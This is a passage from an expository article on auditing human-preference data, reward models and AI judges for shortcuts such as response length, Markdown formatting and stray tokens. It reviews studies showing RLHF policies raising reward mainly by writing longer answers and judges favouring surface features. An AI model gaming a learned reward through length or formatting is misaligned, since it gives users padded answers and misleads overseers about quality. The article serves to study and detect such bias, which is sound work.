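If a model that sees the prompt and both full responses gets 70% right, also with constant confidence, the same calculation gives 0.119 bits. Length accounts for 9 of the 20 percentage points above chance, or 45%, but for only about 20% of the bits. The two figures differ because, near 50% accuracy, usable information grows roughly with the square of the distance from chance, and 0.45 squared is about 0.20. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only one could misjudge how much length matters.

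Assuming constant confidence can also understate the score. Suppose 500 of the pairs have a large length difference and the longer response wins 68% of them, while the other 500 have a small difference and split evenly. Overall accuracy is still 59%, but a classifier that assigns the longer response a probability of 68% in the first group and 50% in the second extracts 0.048 bits, twice as much as before. Overconfidence lowers the score. If the classifier assigned the longer response a probability of 80% on every pair, its accuracy would still be 59%, but its score would be −0.14 bits.

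The auditor's choice of measure may make little difference in practice. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) ranked their models by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, and then repeated the analysis in bits. The models ranked in the same order in 40 of 47 cases.

You can't tell from either measure whether the full model uses length. The length heuristic is right on the 590 pairs that the longer response won and wrong on the other 410, which make up the conflicting slice. If 472 of the model's 700 correct answers come from the first group and 228 from the conflicting slice, its accuracy on that slice is 56%. If the split is 531 and 169, its accuracy there is only 41%, which suggests that it relies on length or something close to it. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing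 Failure Attribution*, recommend reporting accuracy on the conflicting slice, which they call residual accuracy. They studied benchmarks in which a judge must find where an AI agent went wrong. On one of them, GPT-4.1 and a classifier that saw only the words of the current turn each solved 82 of 163 cases, but only 36 of those cases were the same.

The threshold of 0.01 bits corresponds to about 56% accuracy at constant confidence, which is the lower end of the interval above. With 1,000 pairs, the auditor can therefore be fairly sure that length beats chance, but not that it clears the threshold by much. With more pairs, even a tiny effect can be clearly distinguished from chance. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, feature weights learned from first turns predicted the preferred response in 54.8% of 17,908 later pairs, with a standard error of 0.4 points. That is 12 standard errors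 above chance, but only 0.007 bits at constant confidence.

The interval of 56% to 62% also assumes that the pairs are independent. If the 1,000 pairs come from 50 prompts with 20 pairs each, the longer response may win every pair for a prompt that calls for a long answer. Even a correlation of 0.1 between the heuristic's results on pairs from the same prompt multiplies the variance by $1 + 19 \times 0.1 = 2.9$, which widens the interval to roughly 54% to 64%. Xu and Gao handle such groups with a bootstrap. They repeatedly draw whole groups at random with replacement, recalculate the accuracy each time, and take the range that contains 95% of the results. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* resamples participants in the same way.

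### How an audit goes wrong

In April 2026, a study reported that small classifiers reading a language model's internal activations could identify the response a person had preferred up to 95.2% of the time. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026), a November revision of that study, withdrew the result. The model, Ouro, is a looped transformer, which runs the same stack of layers four times for every token. The classifiers weren't partial-input baselines, because the activations came from full conversations in Anthropic's preference data. But one of them was a difference classifier with no intercept, and everything that went wrong in the study could also go wrong in a length audit.

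**Splitting.** The difference classifier originally scored 84.5%. Its data had two rows for each pair, the difference between the responses and its negation, and Kirin had split the rows into training and test sets without keeping pairs together. Many test rows were therefore negated copies of training rows, and a classifier without an intercept that gets a row right also gets its negation right. With each pair kept on one side of the split, accuracy fell to 61.5% using activations from the last loop and 60.6% using activations from all four loops.

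The same mistake caused another classifier, which labelled single responses as chosen or rejected, to score 21.75%, far below chance. For 74% of the test responses, the other response in the pair was in the training set, with the same conversation and the opposite label. The classifier tended to copy that label, which was always wrong. The April version used the low score as its main evidence that the model stores preference as a comparison between responses. After a proper split, the classifier scored 54.9%.

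Many datasets have several pairs per prompt, and each prompt's pairs should stay together as a group on one side of the split. In SHP, one Reddit post can supply up to 50 comments, which could form as many as 1,225 pairs. The same comment can win in many of them, so a classifier can memorise that comment. Stanford's researchers put each post entirely in the training, validation or test set, and they suggest limiting the number of pairs per post. Kirin recommends counting the groups that appear on both sides of the split and checking that the count is zero.

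The two conversations in an Anthropic pair are identical until the final response. In an earlier correction, Kirin had kept only the first 384 tokens of each conversation, which cut off the final response in long ones. This made 615 of the 8,000 test pairs identical, in addition to 34 that already were. All 649 scored exactly zero, which the scoring rule counted as an error. That lowered the reported accuracy to 56.5%, although the classifier got 61.5% of the remaining pairs right. Counting ties as half correct raises the total to 60.6%. Keeping the end of each conversation instead fixes the truncation problem. For SHP, Stanford recommends shortening the post and leaving the comments whole.

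**Order.** The 95.2% came from a small neural network that compared the two responses. It had seen them in random order during training, but in every test pair the preferred response came first. When Kirin repeated the test, accuracy was 94.9% in that order and 19.2% with the responses swapped. In 75.8% of pairs the network picked the first response both times. To separate content from position, let $s(c,r)$ be the score with the chosen response first and $s(r,c)$ the score with it second:

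$$\text{content} = \tfrac12\big[s(c,r)-s(r,c)\big], \qquad \text{position} = \tfrac12\big[s(c,r)+s(r,c)\big]$$

Judged on the content part alone, the network was 64.7% accurate. The April version had checked for order effects by swapping the responses in 100 pairs, and found a correlation of −0.94 between the original and swapped scores. This check couldn't detect the network's constant bonus for the first response, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change a correlation.

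The April version also reported that rejected responses were longer on average, based on 500 pairs. But on all 8,552 test pairs, the longer response was the preferred one 52.9% of the time. An accuracy measured on 500 pairs has a 95% interval of more than four points either way, which is too wide to establish the direction of such a small effect.

### Choosing the classifier

Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of model family as a hypothesis about how the input encodes the label. A single weight on word count can only represent longer answers as always better or always worse. If raters prefer answers of about 200 words to both shorter and longer ones, a classifier with this single weight may miss the pattern. One solution is to sort word counts into ranges, give each range its own weight, and subtract the two responses' scores as before. For a network $g$ that reads both responses together,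 Kirin uses $\frac12[g(A,B)-g(B,A)]$, so swapping the responses always flips the prediction.

The benefit of a more flexible classifier seems to depend on the features. Spangher and colleagues combined scores for named qualities of a text, such as rhythm or clarity, using logistic regression, two kinds of tree-based model, neural networks and a kernel method. The choice made no difference on held-out data. For Kirin's features, which were thousands of raw activations, a small neural network that scored each response separately beat the linear classifier by 3.3 points. Giving a network both responses together added another 0.7 points, with an interval of 0.0 to 1.4. Logistic regression is therefore a reasonable default for word counts and formatting, but for raw text an auditor should try a more flexible classifier before reporting that a cue is absent.

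A stronger classifier can also memorise more. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) measures this in grammar experiments by giving each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so a classifier can learn the labels only by memorising words. A version for preference data would give each response a fixed random score and relabel every pair to prefer the higher-scoring response. High accuracy on the test pairs would then mean that the classifier had memorised responses that also occurred in training.

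### Shuffled labels and planted cues

An easier control is to shuffle the training labels and retrain. *PRAISE* (2026), a guide for scientists who reimplement published models, recommends this when a result looks too good. Performance should drop to chance, and if it stays well above that, there is probably a leak or an error in the evaluation.

The result of a shuffled-label test depends on what the auditor shuffles. *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (2017) considers medical data with several recordings per person. If one person's recordings are in both the training and test sets, a classifier can score away from chance even on shuffled labels, because it can identify the person. The equivalent test for preference data is to toss a coin for each pair's label before creating any extra rows. In Kirin's original set-up, this would have exposed the leak, because the mirrored rows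 would still have matched and accuracy would have stayed high. Shuffling the rows separately would have broken the match and hidden the leak by producing accuracy of about 50%. Tossing a coin for each pair would also have revealed the truncation error, because with 649 of 8,000 pairs automatically wrong, accuracy on shuffled labels should average about 46%.

*Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026) shows that an average shuffled score at chance doesn't rule out leakage, and that every step that uses the labels has to be repeated after each shuffle. In one of its tests, the split between training and test data depended on the labels, and redoing the split each time lowered the highest shuffled score from 0.821 to 0.709. Repeating model selection, by contrast, raised the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores from 0.676 to 0.715, so a real result had to score higher to stand out.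 An auditor who tries 20 features and reports the best one likewise has to repeat that selection after each shuffle.

Shuffling tests for false alarms, while planting a cue tests whether an audit can detect one that is present. Spangher and colleagues planted several artifacts in their data, and their tests detected all of them. In one case, they added a footnote mark to 55% of the positive jokes and 15% of the negative ones. The same method works for preference pairs. If 55% of chosen responses and 15% of rejected ones carry the mark, independently of each other, then picking the marked response, and guessing when both or neither have the mark, is right 70% of the time. If a classifier's input includes the mark and it scores well below 70% on those pairs, it has a fault, and its low scores on real cues aren't reliable either.

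## How well does length alone predict the preferred response?

On most of the preference datasets researchers have checked, the length heuristic is right between 53% and 63% of the time. Evaluation sets vary much more, from chance to 96%. Even when the heuristic is right only 55% or 60% of the time, reward models trained on the data can rely on length far more than you would expect from that figure.

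### Results by source of label

Singhal and colleagues tested the length heuristic on three datasets with different kinds of label. It was right on 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT, where human raters compared long answers to general questions. Its accuracy was 59.6% in Stack, where upvotes determine the preferred answer to a technical question, and 63.1% in RLCD, where the labels come from how the pairs were constructed. Reward models that read the prompt and the responses reached 61.5%, 70% and 80% on the same datasets. Length alone therefore achieved between 44% and 50% of the reward models' improvement over chance.

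Zhang and colleagues used the small language model T5-base to measure how many bits of information length provides about the preference label. On SHP, the Reddit dataset, the difference in length provided 0.066 bits, while the full text provided 0.117. For a well-calibrated classifier, these figures correspond to accuracies of at most about 65% and 70%.

In another of their tests, length's share of the usable information in SHP was 49% rather than 56%. Once T5 had the length difference, the text added 0.069 bits, for a total of 0.135. Length's share was lower because this total was larger than the total from the text alone, from which T5 had evidently not extracted everything about length. On the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data, length contained 0.037 bits and the text added 0.079, so length's share was 32%.

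These estimates are rough. When Zhang and colleagues padded the shorter response to the length of the longer one, 0.031 bits of usable information remained in SHP. Giving T5 the original text as well added 0.073 bits, for a total of 0.104, less than the 0.117 it got from the original text alone. By definition, extra input can't reduce usable information, so at least one estimate must be wrong by several thousandths of a bit. The gap between SHP and Anthropic's data is larger than that discrepancy.

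Zhang and colleagues conclude that the length artifact is more prevalent in web data than in crowdsourced data, and the results for Stack and WebGPT are consistent with this. But the datasets differ in more than their labels, so the comparison doesn't show that Reddit voters care more about length than paid raters do. For example, people wrote the Reddit comments in SHP, while language models wrote the responses in Anthropic's data.

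Results for Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which combines helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, also depend on which pairs you test. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) found that chosen responses in the full dataset were longer by an average of only 2.87 words, or 16 characters, and that most pairs differed very little. In Kirin's count of the test set, the longer response was preferred only 52.9% of the time. But in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) reported 58% for another split of the same data.

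A likely explanation is that longer responses tend to win the helpfulness comparisons and shorter ones the harmlessness comparisons. Pooling them can then bring the average effect of length close to zero even though length matters in both. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on the harmlessness pairs alone, generated several responses to each prompt, and found a correlation of about −0.3 between length and reward. Training a policy with this reward model didn't make its answers longer. These results make sense because a short refusal is often harmless. An auditor should therefore test the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons separately.

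This might also explain why adding length as a separate input raised the accuracy of Oprea and Bâra's best reward model from 72% to 75%, a large gain for a feature that barely separates chosen from rejected responses. They suggest that weak features become useful in combination with others. Length would combine with the type of request in this way if its effect changed direction from one type to another, but they didn't test for that.

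*JudgmentBench* (2026) has both constructed and human labels for the same outputs. The longer output was the one intended to be better in 99.3% of pairs, but human annotators chose the intended winner only 66.9% of the time. Always picking the longer output would therefore match almost all of the constructed labels but only about 67% of the human ones. Even that 67% may partly reflect the longer outputs' better content.

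Length could also predict human choices only because better models write longer answers. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* held the prompt, the generating model and the position of the response constant. Length was still the feature most strongly associated with people's choices, although the survey hadn't asked participants about it. In later turns, where both responses came from the same model, length had a weight of 1.84, compared with 1.12 for relevance and 0.83 for coherence. Differences between models therefore can't explain the whole effect.

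*PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of multilingual evaluation, found that both people and AI judges slightly favoured longer responses, people a little more so. AI judges picked the longer response about 60% of the time when the two responses differed by 40 to 100 words. Their preference weakened when the difference exceeded 100 words, perhaps because some of the longest responses were gibberish.

An AI judge doesn't reward every kind of length, though. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 compare its own normal answers with versions that repeated the same text three times. The repeated versions won less than half the time. Answers written to be more detailed won more often than normal ones, and concise answers won less often.

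Hu and colleagues also surveyed 14 widely used preference datasets and found that chosen responses were generally longer than rejected ones. They attribute this to human raters, but the survey doesn't show the cause because it doesn't isolate human judgement. One dataset replaces the chosen responses in Anthropic's data with answers from GPT-4, another compares answers by people and ChatGPT, and a third takes its labels from a reward model. The datasets also aren't independent, since two are versions of UltraFeedback and others combine existing collections.

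| Source of label | Dataset | How well length predicts the label | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | WebGPT | 55.7% | Singhal and colleagues |
| Human raters | HH-RLHF, test set | 52.9% | Kirin |
| Human raters | HH-RLHF, another split | 58% | Zhao and colleagues |
| Human raters | HH-RLHF, helpfulness only | 0.037 bits | Zhang and colleagues |
| Human raters | JudgmentBench | about 67% | *JudgmentBench* |
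| Upvotes | Stack | 59.6% | Singhal and colleagues |
| Upvotes | SHP | 0.066 bits | Zhang and colleagues |
| AI judges | PARIKSHA, differences of 40 to 100 words | about 60% | *PARIKSHA* |
| Construction | RLCD | 63.1% | Singhal and colleagues |
| Construction | JudgmentBench | 99.3% | *JudgmentBench* |

### Why a weak average can hide a strong influence

Of the three datasets that Singhal and colleagues tested, WebGPT had the weakest link between length and the preference label, but its reward model's scores correlated most strongly with length. They generated eight responses to each prompt and calculated the correlation between length and reward within each set. The average was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.67 for RLCD and 0.55 for Stack. Comparing the length baselines of two datasets therefore doesn't tell you which will produce a reward model that depends more on length.

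To find out where the dependence came from, Singhal and colleagues followed individual pairs through training. They trained each reward model for five passes over the data and, after every pass except the first, recorded the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. The average of these differences is the model's *confidence* in the pair. A large positive value means that the model's scores strongly match the label, and a large negative value means that they strongly contradict it.

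Most pairs had a confidence close to zero, so the models had learned little about them. Singhal and colleagues then grouped the pairs by confidence and found that the length heuristic was steadily more accurate in the higher-confidence groups. The longer response had won in most of the pairs that the models got right most confidently, and had lost in the overwhelming majority of those they got wrong most confidently.

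An overall average can conceal this. For example, if the longer response won 90% of the time in 100 pairs and 52% of the time in another 900, the length heuristic would be right on 55.8% of all pairs, almost the same as on WebGPT. If the reward model can't find a consistent pattern in the 900 pairs, it may learn mostly from the strong pattern in the other 100.

Singhal and colleagues suspect that the models learned to favour length from a small set of easy pairs. Their plots are good evidence that the models relied on length, but weaker evidence about which pairs were responsible. Any model that scores responses by length will be confidently right when the longer response won and confidently wrong when it lost, no matter how it learned to use length.

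Retraining only on low-confidence pairs lowered the correlation between length and reward from 0.55 to 0.31 on Stack, as you would expect if easy pairs caused the correlation, but only from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT. An overall length imbalance can't be the full explanation either, because the correlation on RLCD was still 0.62 after length balancing.

On SHP, Zhang and colleagues found that predictions from length were right more often when the length difference was large. When the prediction from length was right, the rest of the text usually added almost nothing. Zhao and colleagues found that reward rises roughly linearly with length for short responses, then levels off, and sometimes falls slightly for very long ones. A single accuracy figure averages over this variation, so reporting the length heuristic's accuracy separately for small, medium and large length differences is more informative.

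### Training a policy on length alone

If a reward model mostly measures length, a policy trained with it should increase its reward mainly by writing more. Singhal and colleagues tested this by sorting outputs from before and after RLHF into 20-token length ranges. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 among outputs of similar length. Changes other than length accounted for about 2% of the gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

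The 2% figure for WebGPT is uncertain because few outputs from before and after training had similar lengths. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, which kept the lengths closer together. The shares were then 15% for WebGPT, 19% for RLCD and 57% for Stack. Stack's share may be higher partly because the starting model's answers were already close to the limit on output length, which left the policy little room to write more.

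They then replaced the learned reward model with a formula that knows nothing about the content of a response:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

Here $\mathrm{len}(y)$ is the response's length in tokens and $L$ is a target length. With the WebGPT target of 156 tokens, a response of 156 tokens gets a reward of 1, and responses of 78 or 234 tokens get 0.5.

The following table shows how often each method's outputs beat the starting model's, with their average length in tokens in brackets. The starting model's outputs averaged 100 tokens on WebGPT, 203 on Stack and 59 on RLCD.

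| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with the learned reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| RLHF with the length formula | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length formula without the drift penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight outputs from the starting model | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length formula did about as well as the learned reward models on all three datasets, but making answers longer wasn't enough by itself. On WebGPT, the policy trained on the formula won 56% of its comparisons at a length of 118 tokens, while picking the longest of eight outputs won only 48% at 141 tokens. Removing the drift penalty hurt results on WebGPT and RLCD, even though it made answers longer. Singhal and colleagues think the penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to reach the target length with more descriptive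 answers.

AlpacaFarm judged these comparisons. It simulates human raters with 12 "annotators" built on OpenAI models, and Singhal and colleagues warn that it may favour longer answers. However, the longest outputs lost more often than they won on WebGPT, which suggests that length alone had little effect on its judgments. Each win rate comes from about 500 prompts, so its margin of error is roughly four points either way, and the differences between the first two rows are too small to be meaningful.

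The experiment therefore doesn't show that people would find the two policies equally good, but it does show that an improved win rate is poor evidence that a reward model has learned anything more than length. The models also date from 2023 and were small, with 7 billion parameters each. Reward models with 13 billion parameters were only slightly more accurate, but this is weak evidence about the much larger ones in use today.

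### Length in evaluation sets

Length can also predict the labels in datasets for testing reward models and AI judges. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) trained a length-only classifier on each of eight evaluation sets and measured its accuracy on held-out pairs. They call this accuracy the *surface-confound score*. The table compares it with the average accuracy of 50 AI judges, which evaluated each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the first or second answer.

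| Evaluation set | Length-only classifier | Average of 50 AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 68.4% |
| LLMBar, adversarial part | 80% | 45.6% |
| RewardBench, easy part | 77% | 81.5% |
| MT-Bench | 62% | 69.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 61.6% |
| JudgeBench | 52% | 54.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51% | 60.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 49% | 58.2% |

The comparison favours the classifier, which learned from labels in the same evaluation set, while the judges did not. Even with this advantage, length trailed the average judge by surprisingly little, less than three points, on Chatbot Arena, a large collection of choices by ordinary users. On HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which consist partly or wholly of safety comparisons, length was no better than guessing.

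The score doesn't show whether longer or shorter responses win, because the classifier learns the direction from the labels. This makes the 96% on RewardBench 2 hard to interpret. Mukherjee and Sitaram write that the benchmark's builders designed it so that length predicts the label, but they don't explain in the main text or appendix how they formed the pairs or which length tends to win. The result may reflect how they selected or prepared the pairs rather than the benchmark itself, so other users of RewardBench 2 should run the test on their own version.

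A classifier with nine surface features, including length, position, lists, headings and bold text, reached 98% accuracy on the same pairs. Judging the content could add almost nothing to that accuracy, but the content could still be informative. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained another classifier on the judges' internal activations after removing the influence of all nine features. It still scored 8.6 points higher than a control with shuffled labels.

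LLMBar's result is easier to explain, because its adversarial part deliberately pairs a good answer with a worse one that looks better on the surface, for example because it is longer or more polished. Always choosing the shorter answer is right 79.9% of the time on this part, and always choosing the longer one is right only about 20% of the time, so most of it is a conflicting slice for the length heuristic. On the same part, 72% of the judges scored below chance, although their median accuracy on the benchmark's easy part was 89%.

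When Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the signal for length from the judges' activations, the length bias disappeared but agreement with human labels didn't improve, so a preference for length wasn't the judges' only problem. The benchmark's design also rewards the opposite shortcut. A judge that prefers short answers would score 80% on the adversarial part, so a high score there means little unless the judge also does well on pairs in which the longer answer is better.

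## Do formatting, wording or token-level traces predict it?

Formatting predicts which response people prefer, but longer answers also tend to contain more formatting, so its effect is hard to separate from that of length. The results for wording are mixed. Varied vocabulary helps predict the votes of French users, while rare words and non-English text predict almost nothing in two other datasets. There is little evidence about token-level traces, such as a stray space or a leftover end marker, although a model trained on the data could easily learn them.

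### Counting formatting and allowing for the model

Most chatbots format their answers in Markdown, which uses ordinary characters to mark layout, such as hash signs at the start of a line for a heading and double asterisks for bold text. A short program can count the headings, list items, bold passages, code blocks and emoji in each response. An auditor can then give the differences in these counts between the two responses to the same kind of classifier used for differences in word count.

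In the blog post *chatbot arena analysis*, ascl1u used eleven features covering length, sentence complexity, formatting and tone to predict the winner in about 98,000 votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). The AUC was 0.656, which corresponds to about 61% accuracy if the classifier's scores are roughly normally distributed. Length alone reached 59% accuracy on Mukherjee and Sitaram's sample from the same site, so the other ten features may add little.

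A score like this doesn't show that voters like formatting. On an arena, where users compare answers from two anonymous models, the stronger models may simply format more. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group that started Chatbot Arena, deals with this by adding style to the Bradley-Terry model that ranks the competitors:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_a - \beta_b + \sum_f \gamma_f z_f\Big)$$

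Here $\beta_a$ and $\beta_b$ are the strengths of the models that wrote responses A and B, $z_f$ measures how much more of feature $f$ response A has, and $\gamma_f$ is the weight on that feature. A logistic regression estimates the strengths and the weights together.

To calculate $z_f$, LMSYS divides the difference between the two counts by their sum, then rescales the result over all votes. A 20-token gap therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33 before rescaling) than between answers of 500 and 520 (0.02). The weight on length was 0.249, so if two models are equally strong, an answer that is longer by one standard deviation wins about 56% of the time. The weight on bold text was 0.019, which raises the chance of winning from 50% to 50.5%.

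The strengths absorb whatever is constant about a model, including its usual style. The weights then reflect whether a model does better when its answer is longer or more heavily formatted than usual, relative to its opponent's. This regression isn't a partial-input baseline, because its inputs include which model wrote each response. The strengths belong in a test of whether voters respond to formatting, but an auditor who wants to know how well formatting predicts the labels should leave them out.

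### What predicts votes in a French arena

In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,113 French-language votes on answers from 116 models in Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. They dropped ties and measured only the text a user could see when voting, since 11% of the conversations continued after the vote.

They used the same regression, but with ordinary differences in the counts instead of LMSYS's relative ones. The table shows how much a response's odds of winning rise when it has one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival.

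| Feature | On its own | With the other formatting features | With length and wording as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| List items | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

These effects are modest. For two equally strong models, 19% higher odds mean a 54% chance of winning. The effects also overlap heavily. Headers and lists lose about 60% of their apparent effect once the regression includes the other formatting features, and in the last column the estimate for lists is no longer distinguishable from zero. That column uses a slightly smaller sample of 127,092 votes, but the smaller sample doesn't explain the drop in the effect of bold text, which was +20.4% on the same votes before the regression included length and wording.

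The wording measures included two versions of lexical diversity. The *type-token ratio* is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. It falls as a text gets longer, because common words recur. The moving-average version, MATTR, calculates the ratio within a sliding window of 50 words, so it barely depends on length. An increase of one standard deviation in MATTR raised the odds of winning by 16.8%, while the estimate for the plain ratio was −26.3%. An auditor who tested only the plain ratio might conclude that voters dislike varied vocabulary, when the ratio largely reflects length.

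Length raised the odds by 8.3% in the full regression. Its effect was the largest when Zilinskas and colleagues first added it to the formatting features, but shrank when they added the wording measures that overlap with it. Length also mattered more among short answers (+44.6%) than among long ones (+6.3%), while lexical diversity mattered more among long answers (+16.5%) than among short ones (+4.5%).

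Much of what an auditor would see in the raw data came from differences between models. Without controlling for model strength, the estimate for bold text rose from +11.0% to +29.1%, and for average sentence length from +2.3% to +23.7%. Long sentences therefore help identify the models that tend to win, but they do little to predict which of a given model's answers win.

The overall averages also hide differences between tasks and between conversation lengths. Code blocks had almost no effect in the formatting-only regression, but they raised the odds by 13.1% for coding requests and lowered them by 6.1% for writing requests. Keyword rules sorted the requests into tasks, and nobody has validated those rules on this dataset, so the exact figures are uncertain. Bold text raised the odds by 30.1% when users voted after one exchange and by 7.4% when they voted after several. Longer conversations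 may give users better evidence than layout, but users chose whether to continue, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

This evidence doesn't show whether formatting misleads voters or makes an answer better, but adjusting for formatting does change the rankings. When Zilinskas and colleagues switched on the style adjustment on the live Compar:IA leaderboard in July 2026, GPT-5.3 rose from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium 2508 fell from second to 28th.

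In their research data, however, the formatting-adjusted ranking agreed slightly less well with each of the seven capability benchmarks they checked than the raw ranking did. The rank correlation with the broadest benchmark, the Epoch Capabilities Index, fell from 0.717 to 0.703. With only 10 to 38 models per benchmark, the differences were too small to be conclusive, but they don't support the idea that the adjustment removes only bias. Settling the question would require an experiment that shows people the same content with different formatting.

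### Clinicians and LMArena users

Expert raters might be less influenced by formatting. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,571 preferences from 357 clinicians, who asked their own medical questions and compared answers from 12 models. It counted formatting relative to the total in the two responses, as LMSYS had, so its weights are roughly comparable with LMArena's. The 2025 figures come from *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues), which added emoji and tone to LMArena's regression.

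| Feature | LMSYS, 2024 | Chen and colleagues, 2025 | Wu and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 | 0.118 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 | 0.085 |
| List items | 0.031 | 0.020 | −0.399 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.631 |
| Emoji | not tested | −0.004 | not tested |

The clinicians' choices had a strong association with bold text, a negative one with lists, and no significant one with length or headers. The 95% interval for length runs from −0.073 to 0.322, which includes both of LMArena's values, so clinicians may care about length as much as LMArena's users do. The data are therefore too limited to support Wu and colleagues' conclusion that length doesn't meaningfully contribute to perceived quality once the regression includes other factors. In the raw data, preferred answers were longer, with a median of 4,386 characters against 3,804.

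The results for bold text and lists may be partly due to how Wu and colleagues counted. They treated every hyphen or asterisk followed by a space as a list item. The asterisks that close a bold phrase are usually followed by a space too, so a literal count would record many bold phrases as list items. When two counts overlap, a regression can give them large weights with opposite signs. The search patterns for Compar:IA are stricter and, for example, match a header's hash signs only at the start of a line. Still, one clinician praised an answer for offering more information "instead of just a list", so some of the dislike may be real.

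On LMArena, formatting matters little once the regression includes length. When LMSYS left length out, the weight on lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111 and the weight on bold text from 0.019 to 0.056, because both features partly stand in for length. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, published in July 2025, describes the weights as fairly stable over time. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), the site has shown the style-adjusted ranking by default since May 2025.

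But the same weights may not apply to every kind of answer. In August 2025, LMArena (now called Arena) announced in its *Leaderboard Changelog* that style had different effects on answers based on web searches, and it went back to the unadjusted ranking for those answers.

The regression can also include features from outside the text. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival arena that adjusts for loading time as well as length and Markdown. In May 2026, Arena added terms for two biases it had found in votes from a new kind of comparison inserted into ordinary chats: users favoured the answer on the left and models from the same organisation as the model that had written the earlier turns. A partial-input audit of such data would need to check position and conversation history even if length and formatting predicted nothing.

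### Tone, profanity, rare words and other languages

Chen and colleagues had a Gemini model sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of comparisons, but very negative answers also beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them and dislike it when the model holds back. After they adjusted for model strength and style, the weights on tone ranged only from −0.043 for negative answers to 0.029 for very positive ones, much smaller than the weight on length.

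For preference datasets in the narrower sense, Zhang and colleagues tested three kinds of wording with T5-base. In the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data, they used a list of 1,383 profane words. Profanity in the two responses helped predict which one crowdworkers preferred, but the full text added further predictive information. Zhang and colleagues consider this the right outcome, for the same reasons as in their hate-speech example.

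They also tested whether rare words predict upvotes in the Reddit dataset SHP. They scored each word by how seldom it occurs in the Brown Corpus, a standard sample of American English, and averaged the scores over the response. This average gave T5 only 0.006 bits about the label, which is equivalent to an accuracy of at most about 55% and is below their threshold of 0.01 bits. Word rarity passed the threshold on some forums that call for specialist knowledge, including askscience and askcarguys. Technical terms may signal expertise on those forums and make no difference elsewhere, so an audit of the whole dataset can miss a cue that matters in part of it.

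The third test used UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labeled. Zhang and colleagues had noticed that many of its non-English examples were poor translations. T5 extracted only 0.0003 bits from the non-English words, compared with 0.0247 bits from the full text. They conclude that UltraFeedback is in practice monolingual. But averaging over all pairs makes any rare feature look unimportant. If only 1% of pairs contained non-English text, for example, 0.0003 bits overall would mean 0.03 bits in those pairs, more than the full-text average for the dataset. The result also depends on T5, which was trained mostly on English text, and a multilingual model might extract more.

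### Traces too small to read

Language models process text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks and special markers. Many models have one token for "The" and another for "The" with a space in front of it. A difference that no reader would notice can therefore be as easy for a model to detect as a different word.

Such a trace reveals the label only if it is more common on one side. By the same calculation as for a planted footnote mark, a trace found in a share $p_c$ of chosen responses and $p_r$ of rejected ones gives an accuracy of

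$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,(p_c - p_r).$$

If 30% of chosen responses and 10% of rejected ones keep a stray end marker, the marker alone gives 60% accuracy, about as much as length does in many datasets. Each of the following traces could end up mostly on one side:

| Trace | How it could come to mark one response |
|---|---|
| End-of-sequence token, which tells a model that the text is over | The program that saves one response removes the token, and the program that saves the other keeps it |
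| Leading space | The builder cuts one response out of a longer conversation and takes the other straight from a model |
| Chat-template remnant, such as a speaker's label | One model carries on and writes the user's next message too |
| Encoding difference, such as curly instead of straight quotation marks | One response comes from a web page and the other from a model |
| Cut-off ending | One model reaches the limit on output length more often |

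The risk is greatest in constructed datasets, because the chosen and rejected responses often come from separate procedures. Human raters normally see formatted text, without end-of-sequence tokens or leading spaces. If one of these traces predicts a human label, it probably correlates with something else, such as which model wrote the response. An AI judge that receives the raw text could be influenced by the trace directly. Human raters and AI judges can both see cut-off endings, which are often a good reason to reject a response, but an audit that shortens its inputs can also create them by mistake.

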